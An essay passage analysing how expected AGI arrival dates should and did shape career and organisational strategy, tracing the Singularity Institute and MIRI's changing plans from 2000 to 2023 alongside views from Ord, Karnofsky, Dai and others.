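The last row allows for retirement, which the simple calculation ignores. Retirement matters more when AGI is distant, because it is then more likely to end the career first. Even someone certain that AGI will never come would need a 14% rise in output to justify spending five of their forty years on training. A doctorate that doubles a researcher's output meets every threshold, while a course that raises output by a third meets the threshold only if the median is 30 years away.

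These results depend heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly eight years, it could not arrive before the course ended, but only three useful years would remain instead of eight. Yearly output would then have to rise by 167% to make up for the lost years. If the date were exactly 30 years away, the required rise would be 20%. Two people with the same median but different distributions around it can therefore have good reason to make different choices about a degree.

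The model also gives every year before AGI equal weight. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses weights that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed for decisions, as distinct from his forecasts, to assess whether a master's degree is worthwhile. About 15% of the weight fell before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. These weights favour the degree, because the years after it carry more weight than the years spent on it. The post adds that leverage in early scenarios can change the result a great deal.

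Other omissions could change the answer in either direction. Students can do useful research during a course, and some jobs require the qualification. But AI may learn the skill before AGI arrives, which would leave the graduate with less to contribute. Graduates might also still do some useful work after AGI overtakes them.

### Plans that do not rely on one date

Twelve years after his paper on timing, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody has enough evidence to choose between short and long timelines, and that people should plan for a range covering several decades. He wants immediate defensive work in case AGI comes early, and plans for a later arrival that allow for how the world will have changed by then. One person can't prepare equally well for 2028 and 2050, but a community can divide the work. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038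 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

AI developers can prepare for this uncertainty by keeping safety measures ready. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for "anytime" measures, which developers can build into current systems and apply whenever they become necessary. The paper treats AGI before 2030 as plausible and leaves out foundational research that might take many years to produce results, though such research could bring larger benefits. Anytime measures protect against an early date, but a field that worked on nothing else would waste the extra time if the date turned out to be late.

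Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to AI's effects. They favour a broad set of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so some will reach people who intend harm, however well the leading companies align their own models. Better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases is useful whether the attacker uses an AI model from 2026, one from 2040, or no AI.

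Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples of why such change can be slow. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Safety-critical fields often still use simple statistical models decades after researchers invented better ones. Kapoor and colleagues would study whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing, rather than assume that superintelligence will do away with clinical trials or that trials must always take years.

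The value of resilience depends less on when AGI arrives than the value of most technical research does, but it depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Stronger institutions will help in 2030 or in 2060 if human organisations limit how fast AI can act, but they might make little difference in either year if a superintelligence could get round those organisations within weeks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related criticism of the earlier essay, arguing that it is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any previous technology. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can automate its own research, partly as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

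Institutions are also slow to reform, which is the premise of the approach. A health service that needs ten years to change how it tests drugs or detects outbreaks will gain little from a programme begun two years before those changes are needed. Russell's point about preparation time therefore applies to resilience as much as to alignment, and the case for starting early does not depend on believing that AGI is near.

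## The Singularity Institute's plans, 2000 to 2012

Between 2000 and 2012, the Singularity Institute first tried to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, then asked how anyone could build one safely, and then put much of its effort into conferences, essays and recruiting. The early dates it expected for superintelligence passed during these years, which may have contributed to the changes in its plans. To judge whether a new date caused a change, we give the most weight to the reasons its decision-makers stated at the time. We also consider whether the expected date changed before the plan did, and whether money, staff or a new view of the technical problem would explain the change just as well.

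### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wrote "The Plan to Singularity" to change the future rather than predict it, and put his predictions in an appendix. There he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate, nobody intervened, and none of the others arrived first and sped it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology: machines that build things atom by atom | 2010 or earlier |
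| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that raise intelligence by linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People altered as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading: copying a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

The target of 2010 comes from the ten-year gap between nanotechnology and AI. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack. He argued that these weapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons, which had helped to prevent a nuclear war. He thought that most people would probably die and that all life in the solar system might be destroyed.

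His estimates of when nanotechnology would arrive made building AI quickly look like the safe course. He first put the median at 2012, with a 65% chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. If the remaining probability falls equally on either side, nanotechnology had roughly a 12% chance of arriving by 2005, a 37% chance by 2010 and a 97% chance by 2020. An AI finished in 2005 would probably have come before nanotechnology, while one finished in 2020 would almost certainly have come too late. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the median to 2010 or earlier, and he began to fear that the real deadline was closer to 2005.

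Yudkowsky's 2010 date was a target for when he needed to finish, not a forecast of when he would. He could have rated his chances of meeting it as poor and still have been right to try, because he judged an action by how far it shifted the probabilities of good and bad futures. In his example, one action leads to a nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. Another reduces these probabilities to 20% and 45%. If the war is as bad as the Singularity is good, the second action is better, because with it the Singularity is 25 percentage points more likely than war, compared with 20 for the first. However, the 2010 target depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that did fail, as Garfinkel later emphasised when criticising Yudkowsky's record.

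Unusually, Yudkowsky also wrote down what he would have done with more time. He expected the Institute to start with one or two full-time programmers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. Given unlimited time, he thought, a group with that level of funding could probably reach the Singularity. He wanted a whole AI industry because he doubted that he had unlimited time. The deadline also affected smaller choices, such as which uses of AI to promote. For the next ten years or so, he wanted to speed up those that would help economies to cope, such as education, and hold back those that would cause mass unemployment. If the Singularity took longer than that, economies would have to adapt. He was also prepared to oppose or evade AI regulation, and to move the programming project to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient.

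He also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. He thought the best preparation was to design a crude seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. Existing computers could not run it, but nanotechnology would soon produce computers that could. He also suggested designing refuges in space and storing AI research where it would survive a nuclear war. Work on AI was therefore useful to his plans whichever technology came first.

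His reasoning left out the possibility that AI itself would be the disaster. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about the kind of Singularity people should accept. MIRI now says that its founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, building AI sooner would not make it less safe, but if the assumption was wrong, rushing to build AI to escape nanotechnology could lead to people being killed by AI instead.

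In 2002, Bostrom made a version of the argument that did not need the assumption. He accepted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them eventually anyway. A superintelligence that came first could help with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology that came first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a better argument, but it overlooks that if superintelligence came later, people might use the extra years to learn how to make it safe.

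### From a target to a best guess

By October 2000, the new Institute's website gave a guess of 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", which depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky had offered 2010 only as a deadline in January, but his organisation now gave it as one of the two most likely dates.

In the same months, Yudkowsky dropped the plan to create an AI industry and went back to the idea of a private team. His reason was that seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. That would explain both the new plan and the new date, since a project that needs fewer resources is easier to do alone and to finish early. Neither change had to cause the other. Fundraising may also have influenced the date, because a new charity has good reason to offer donors a result within ten years.

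Lack of money plausibly explains only part of why the Institute missed the 2008 date. In the plan, Yudkowsky estimated that two programmers could begin with about $100,000, and that $300,000 would keep the project going for at least three years. By early 2011 the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, which was far less than he had once hoped for but more than he had thought he needed to start.

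The Institute started on the tools in July 2001, when it launched Flare, a programming language for AI. It cancelled the project in 2003. Its staff later explained that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to solve.

### The turn to Friendly AI

According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's first mission, which stayed on its tax forms until 2006, was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In June 2001 it published the first full version of "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's account of how to design an AI that would keep good goals while it rewrote itself. The Institute had already said on its website that it expected its design to be friendly to humanity, and that it would not exist if it believed otherwise.

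These documents show that the founders were already thinking about their AI's goals in 2000, so the later story of a sudden awakening seems a little too simple. Over the next three years, they came to think that getting those goals right was more necessary and more difficult. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky gave up the belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and the Institute made alignment its focus around 2003. MIRI does not attribute this change to a later expected date for superintelligence.

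A December 2004 message from Yudkowsky, written much closer to the event in reply to Justin Corwin, supports this. He described his own mistake as an example of how arguing with people can distort one's thinking. When he was younger, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, but in arguing against it he went too far and came to believe that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

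Giving up this belief changed how he thought anyone should build an AI. He had once expected to try clever-looking algorithms and see what worked. Now he wanted to use only algorithms he understood, within a complete theory of how the parts fitted together, and to avoid letting the machine change itself in ways that were only probably safe. These requirements made Friendly AI harder to build than other AI. Programmers who did not care about safety could use anything that worked, which gave their projects an advantage.

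In 2000, the Singularity Institute aimed to finish an AI before anyone developed nanotechnology. By 2004, it aimed to finish a Friendly AI before anyone else built a self-improving AI that was not friendly. An early date for AI had therefore gone from good news to bad. In 2000, faster progress by other researchers brought rescue closer, but by 2004 it left the institute less time to prepare.

Yudkowsky's dates may also have moved later by then, though not far. In the same message he complained that AI academics who had dared to suggest human-level intelligence within thirty years could not bring themselves to consider superhuman intelligence within twenty, or a self-improving AI within ten. He was listing ideas he thought people should take seriously, not making forecasts, but the list suggests that he still considered a self-improving AI by 2014 and superhuman intelligence by 2024 realistic.

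The turn may have been more a cause of his new attitude to dates than a result of any particular date. He told Corwin he had learned the hard way that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. That applies especially to Friendly AI, to which he had just added requirements nobody knew how to meet. If he believed this, he had little basis for promising an AI by 2008.

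### Building a community

MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to establish communities and research fields concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. The preparations began earlier. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that in April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. The Institute hired Tyler Emerson as its director in 2004. The next year it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the people it wanted to recruit.

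The first Singularity Summit, a conference for scientists, investors and the public, took place at Stanford in May 2006. Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias* eventually served the purpose he had planned for the book. LessWrong opened in 2009, and many of the visiting fellows who later came to work at the Institute for a few weeks had first heard of the Institute on that site. The Institute's mission statement in 2007 was about developing safe, self-modifying AI, and by 2010 it included support for a wider research community.

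The Institute still aimed to build AI in these years, and it took up community building as an additional activity that would help it prepare. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, its director of research, and in 2008 it supported the launch of OpenCog, his open-source AI project, which had eleven interns that summer.

In February 2011, Karnofsky, who was then running GiveWell, asked the Institute's staff about their work (Karnofsky 2011). They told him that getting more people interested would lay the groundwork for a team to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference partly to make contacts for such a team. When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would let them expand, they said they had no immediate plans to do so because they still lacked the theoretical groundwork and the right people. They thought the project could cost several million dollars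 a year once they had both.

This is good evidence that the Institute was short of able researchers, and it matches what Yudkowsky had written in 2003. The Institute had no immediate use for more money, so its reason for recruiting was not that it couldn't afford to build an AI. Losing the investor Peter Thiel would still have hurt it badly, because he had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it took in over the previous year. The Summits made a small profit, and the fellows' programme almost paid for itself through donations, so outreach was cheap to continue. That may explain why the Institute did so much of it.

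It is harder to judge how much the shift to later dates contributed. The Institute clearly came to expect superintelligence later at some point. In 2000 its range of expected dates ended in 2020, whereas by 2012 Karnofsky summarised its position as "some chance" of an AI vastly more intelligent than people in the next 20 to 100 years. Recruiting through a long series of essays would also have been a strange choice for someone who still expected to finish by 2010, because readers need time to become researchers and, as Ord later argued, the benefits of recruitment grow with the years available.

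Neither the 2003 appeal nor the 2011 interview gives a later date for superintelligence as a reason for recruiting. The LessWrong surveys can't show that later dates caused the strategy either, because their late medians came from people whom the community-building effort had already attracted, and the strategy began before most of them had heard of the Institute. The shortage of researchers is the best explanation for the change. Longer dates probably made it easier to accept a slow remedy, but a founder who expected superintelligence in 2020 could also have recruited for a few years if he thought he had no chance without a better team.

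### Building Friendly AI or making people smarter first

Some critics thought the Institute was recruiting for the wrong project. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, argued in 2004 that it might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity. One such route was intelligence amplification, or making humans smarter, either as an alternative to superintelligent machines or as preparation for building them. Vinge had discussed this idea in his 1993 essay.

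Dai later made the proposal more specific. Society would invest in cloning or embryo selection, which could produce many more people with an IQ of 180 or above, and would try to delay all significant AI projects until these children had grown up and could work on Friendly AI themselves.

Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, returned to the dispute and argued that the Institute's plan had been bad even given what people knew at the time. He reasoned that a small team working quickly and in secret could not expect to find every hidden flaw in its design. Even cryptographers, who publish their proofs for the whole field to attack, sometimes discover years later that a system they had proved secure rests on a false assumption. Only a reckless team would therefore have switched its AI on. Dai also objected that success would have given a few people power over the whole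 world, which most people would not have accepted, and he believed that the plan had encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

These objections hold whether AI is ten years away or a hundred, but Dai's alternative depends heavily on the date. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected people altered as children to begin contributing in 2030, which would have been too late to help because he expected AI ten years earlier and nanotechnology at least twenty years earlier. If superintelligence came in 2080, the median in the 2011 LessWrong survey, the same people would have fifty years to work on the problem. Yudkowsky rejected uploading by a similar comparison. He thought it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up than AI, so trying to make it arrive first was "basically impossible".

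Amplification should have looked much more attractive once people expected superintelligence later, but it never became a large part of the community's work. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly had discouraged people, but said he had no direct evidence. Another participant in the 2025 discussion recalled several people wrongly assuming that MIRI was already working on amplification. A third possibility is that embryo selection makes many people uncomfortable and offers no quick benefit to those who pay for it. None of these explanations depends on when people expected superintelligence, so if they are right, the shift to later dates had little effect on how much work went into amplification.

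The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the Institute's side, partly as devil's advocate. He pointed out that most existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and thought that those who work on AI had done more to make it powerful than safe. A world with more geniuses would probably make faster progress on both, and reach the same disaster sooner. Selecting for good judgement as well as intelligence might help, but nobody yet knows how to do that, and parents would have no particular reason to want it.

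Byrnes also doubted that anyone could delay AI for long enough. He described Yudkowsky's current view as that people might gain an extra decade or two at most, and would then still need another plan. Raising and educating a researcher takes about that long. If the children began useful work at 25, a fifteen-year delay would be enough only if AI was already at least ten years away when the first of them were born. Dai's proposal therefore depends on how far away AI is without a delay and how long the delay lasts, both of which are uncertain.

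Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, denied that MIRI's established plan had been to build a world-dominating AI itself. But after rereading the old discussions, he accepted that there had been a real strategic debate, in which people had argued explicitly against amplifying human intelligence. He now thought amplification looked much more promising, and noted that Yudkowsky had never rejected it with much confidence. According to Habryka, MIRI now wants an international ban on advanced AI, perhaps followed by a programme to make people smarter. The ban would leave time for such a programme, whereas the dates Yudkowsky gave for superintelligence in 2000 were too early for one.

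Another participant in the discussion works almost entirely on plans that will take several decades to produce results, without being confident that superintelligence is that far away. This participant pointed out that one person can seriously pursue only one or two strategies.

If embryo selection for very high intelligence had been practical in 2010, the oldest children would be sixteen today. They would be too young to help if AGI arrives in 2028, but could make a large difference if it arrives in 2050. This suggests that neither side could win the argument without addressing when AGI would arrive. It doesn't settle whether Dai was right in 2004, when people had reason to take both early and late dates seriously.

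### Karnofsky's doubts about early work

Karnofsky had a different reason for thinking that the Institute might be wasting its time. In a conversation and emails between May and June 2011, he and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's main donors, discussed whether anyone could usefully work on AI safety yet. Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before anyone had built a computer. GiveWell published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

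He expected people to develop powerful specialised AI tools well before AGI. A tool that was very good at philosophy, for example, could quickly produce everything the Institute had worked out and far more. If a discovery would be useful only once AGI was possible, later researchers could therefore probably make it much faster. This goes further than Ord's argument from nearsightedness, because better tools could make even well-chosen early work pointless.

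Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal illness, who will look for a cure even if it may be too early to find one. He also compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, joined the first conversation and objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

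When Karnofsky described AGI as very far in the future, Tallinn asked him for a number and gave his own estimate of at least a 10% chance within two decades. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable and that he did not think it was a key point of disagreement. By "far" he had meant distance in technology more than in time. Even if AGI arrived within twenty years, he expected people to create many revolutionary tools first. They could therefore agree about the date and still disagree about whether to start work, because they expected inventions to arrive in a different order.

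A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Institute. He made three main objections to its argument:

- Even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design of a Friendly AI, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched it on. He quoted Dai's comparison with cryptography and thought it understated the risk.
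- The Institute had ignored the possibility of an AGI that worked as a tool. Google Maps calculates a route and displays it, but does not drive the car. An AGI could likewise recommend actions without taking any, and so help people to study safety by experiment.
- The Institute's work would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

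Karnofsky also mentioned that AGI might not be near enough to matter, but he listed this among several lesser objections and wrote that he would have considered the Institute's case strong if those had been his only objections. This is unusually clear evidence that doubts about timing were not what kept a funder away.

His other reasons concerned the organisation. The Institute wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on other things, including LessWrong posts and rationality training. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he later gave particular weight to the lack of support from experts. He had assumed that computer scientists had good arguments against the Institute's ideas, even if they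 had not bothered to publish them.

The 2000 plan assumed that a seed AI would require an enormous amount of brilliant programming, and that simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. Developers have since made much of their progress by training large networks with ever more computing power, so a theory designed for a hand-written seed AI was always likely to need replacing. Powerful but uneven AI has also arrived before AGI, which is roughly the order Karnofsky expected.

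He was less successful with the distinction between tools and agents. By 2016 he thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also met AI researchers and found that many had not thought about the problem, rather than having hidden arguments against the Institute. By early 2015 he regarded misaligned AI as a real risk. His expected date for transformative AI did not change significantly until later that year.

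## Organisations' strategies, 2013 to 2026

In early 2013 the Singularity Institute became MIRI and gave up most of its other activities to focus on research. Singularity University, a business education company in California, took over its conferences, and the new Center for Applied Rationality took over its rationality training. MIRI changed its plans again in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and each time its leaders explained why in writing. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, which directed much of the field's money and many of its recruits, also published their reasons for prioritising AI.

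### Mathematics for a distant date

MIRI's leaders spent the first three months of 2013 on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. They decided to do less public outreach and to shift their research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. The reasons MIRI (2013) gave had little to do with when superintelligence might arrive. The Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were increasing their own outreach, and both had more prestige than MIRI. Strategy research was hard to buy because few people could do it well. It was also easier to interest academics in mathematics. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

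Dates had a small effect on MIRI's strategy. MIRI said its strategic research rested on assumptions that other academics might not share, including agnosticism about AI timelines. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of them.

One such problem concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose it will switch on a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor acts whenever it finds a proof that an action is safe. The first AI must then trust proofs it has not seen. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. If a formal system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" for some statement φ, it can also prove φ. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can safely trust a successor that reasons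 in a weaker system, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the one before.

This kind of research makes more sense if superintelligence is far off. The problem is the same whether engineers build the AI from neural networks or from something not yet invented, so a solution would still apply if methods changed. But it would not make any existing program safer, and progress in basic mathematics is slow. MIRI also preferred small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to rapid hiring until it knew more about how to produce results efficiently.

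In October 2013 Karnofsky invited Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, to explain its strategy to him, Amodei and another machine learning researcher, Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of handing safety results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now". He expected the results to help only a project that had taken safety seriously from the start. The thirty years was an illustration rather than a forecast, though he evidently found it a natural figure to choose.

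Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a clumsy combination of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from a design built for safety. Steinhardt answered that the more technical safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could add safety, and that designing for safety from the beginning needed the least technical work but far more outreach. The expected date of AGI matters to this disagreement, although nobody in the exchange said so. If AGI comes soon, its builders have probably already chosen their methods, so safety measures they can add late are the most likely to help.

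MIRI reviewed its plan in June 2014 and kept to it. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) cites progress on the mathematics and new interest from AI researchers, who had begun to ask what technical work they and their students could do. It gives no date for AGI. MIRI's stated reasons would all have applied even if its leaders had expected AGI in fifteen years. So although mathematical work suits a distant date, that is poor evidence that they chose it because they expected AGI to be far off.

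### The update of April 2017

In April 2017 MIRI gave a new expectation about AGI as a reason for changing its plans. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. On average, the research staff gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035.

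The staff pointed to the money and excitement in AI research, which they said would attract more talented people. Leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI, and similar groups were showing signs of profitability. The staff also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within a few months it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using known methods and a great deal of computing power. They concluded that matching people in other fields might take fewer new ideas than they had thought. Apart from AlphaGo, this evidence was about how much effort people were putting into AI and did not depend on any theory of how AGI would work.

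MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new groups would have time to enter the field, so the existing leaders would have more influence. It therefore directed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares, its executive director, handed over much of his management and public communication work so that he could do more research.

MIRI changed its research because only work that paid off before AGI would be useful, and because an early AGI would probably have more in common with existing machine learning. It started to explore new directions and to hire software engineers who could test ideas in code. It kept the exploratory work private, at least until late 2017, because a published insight about safe AI might also help somebody build AGI sooner, which would leave less time for alignment research. Privacy also meant that researchers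 did not have to weigh that danger for every result.

Soares's forecasts give an idea of how much work moved out of public view. He rated progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave a 5 in 2016 to public research on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, but expected a 2 in 2017. He expected lower scores in two other areas and no change in the remaining two.

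The April update is the clearest case of a date affecting an organisation's plan, because the decision-makers themselves stated the new expectation, the evidence for it and the changes that followed. But MIRI acknowledged that it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons, and the new expectation mostly made it move "more quickly and confidently". For example, it had already cut back on general outreach to AI researchers after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on practical safety research, was published. This response seems proportionate to a moderate shift in probability, and it fits Cook's later finding that small changes in confidence should make little difference to a funder's spending.

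Money had more to do with the expansion that followed. In April 2017 MIRI planned to spend about $2.25 million that year, up from the $1.75 million planned for 2016. According to MIRI (2018), it raised $5.85 million during 2017, over two and a half times its 2016 total, and about 42% of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency during a boom. By December it hoped to hire around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and to spend $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI (2017) said it had wanted since 2015 to run several research programmes once it could support a larger team. It said that its changed view of the strategic situation led it to start, and that the donations allowed it to grow quickly. MIRI announced the new directions before it could have known how much it would raise that year, so the donations don't explain why it chose them.

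### Secrecy and present-day machine learning

In November 2018 MIRI made its research private by default, publishing a result only after an explicit decision to release it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives speed as the first reason. Researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI also worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI.

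An early date for AGI weakens that last reason. If existing methods are about to produce AGI, MIRI's theories have little time to inspire new methods. Soares recognised this, but staff disagreed widely about timelines, and he was not comfortable with a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. The secrecy was therefore partly a precaution in case AGI came late. MIRI also expected to lose recruits, donors and outside criticism by being secretive, which had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. It could accept these losses in 2018 because it had more money and no longer saw outreach as its strength.

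In 2016 MIRI began a second research agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Soares attributed it to new researchers with their own perspectives and did not consider it a change of strategy. The 2017 expectation that an early AGI would resemble existing systems should have made this agenda more attractive. Yet MIRI reduced its work on the agenda that year, having found it less obviously tractable than its other research, and the people working on it moved to other projects.

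MIRI put more hope in finding a substitute for the foundations of machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Soares and his colleagues thought a system built this way would be too opaque to align, so they looked for other methods of optimisation that people could understand from the start. An earlier expected date for superintelligence favoured research on existing methods, but MIRI gave more weight to its technical objection to them.

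Google DeepMind's safety researchers made the opposite choice in their 2025 approach to technical AGI safety, favouring "anytime" measures over slow foundational research. An early expected date for AGI is a good reason for that choice, but so is DeepMind's business, because a company that trains large neural networks needs safety measures that work on them, whenever it expects AGI. MIRI had no such systems of its own, so it was freer to bet on replacing them.

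### The failure of the new research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that he was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new approaches.

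Soares explained that they had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how hard alignment was and how much time they thought they had. He gave no year and did not mention any change in his timeline. The decision did not require such a change, because discovering that the work is slow has the same effect on a plan as discovering that AGI is closer. If a project needs forty years at its current pace and its leaders expect AGI in twenty, they should abandon it even if their forecast has never changed.

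Lack of money can't explain the decision. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times as much as in 2017. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. The pandemic may have brought the decision forward a little. Many researchers had moved to rural areas to live and work together, and they found they tested ideas and changed direction faster there. MIRI described the retreat from its 2017 research as the biggest of these changes.

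In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee speaking personally called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought the older mathematical research had clearly succeeded, because many of its ideas had become part of how AI researchers discuss agency. If so, the research best suited to a distant date for superintelligence outlasted the project that MIRI had taken up in a hurry.

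### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its view of the danger. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out the new strategy in an update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they would not do so yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

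A footnote to the update reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years, which gives 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most of them said less than ten years, but one said 52, which could account for most of the difference between the median and the mean. If ten people had answered, for instance, leaving out the 52 would lower the mean to 10.4.

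The staff's expected dates for AGI had probably moved earlier since 2017, when they still thought it quite likely that AGI would not exist by 2035. But according to Bourgon, even before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had expected AGI soon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it seem more plausible to some of them that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

Bourgon attributed the new strategy to MIRI having less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that it could persuade people. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a halt had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely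 they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

The public response was probably the deciding cause of MIRI's shift to policy. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI already expected AGI soon and had lost hope in its main research, but it did not make policy its priority because the obstacles to an international agreement looked even worse than the technical ones. Expecting AGI soon gave MIRI a reason to want a halt, but it pursued one only when it found that people would listen.

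One of Bourgon's colleagues, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She supported a short-term push for regulation, though she did not expect much success with it in the next one to three years, and thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work and technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies. Her plan depended on having a medium term, which the staff's median estimate of nine years allowed, so people who accepted the staff's dates could reasonably take either side.

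### Open Philanthropy's twenty-year window

Open Philanthropy made its decision a year before MIRI's 2017 update and used almost the same forecast period. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (May 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident that this figure would survive a thorough investigation, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

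If the chance is the same every year, a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years puts the median about 130 years away, so the estimate was not a prediction that AI would transform the world by 2036. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century off. He argued that work on AI risk was worthwhile even with a 90% chance that it would have no relevance within twenty years, because the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's other work.

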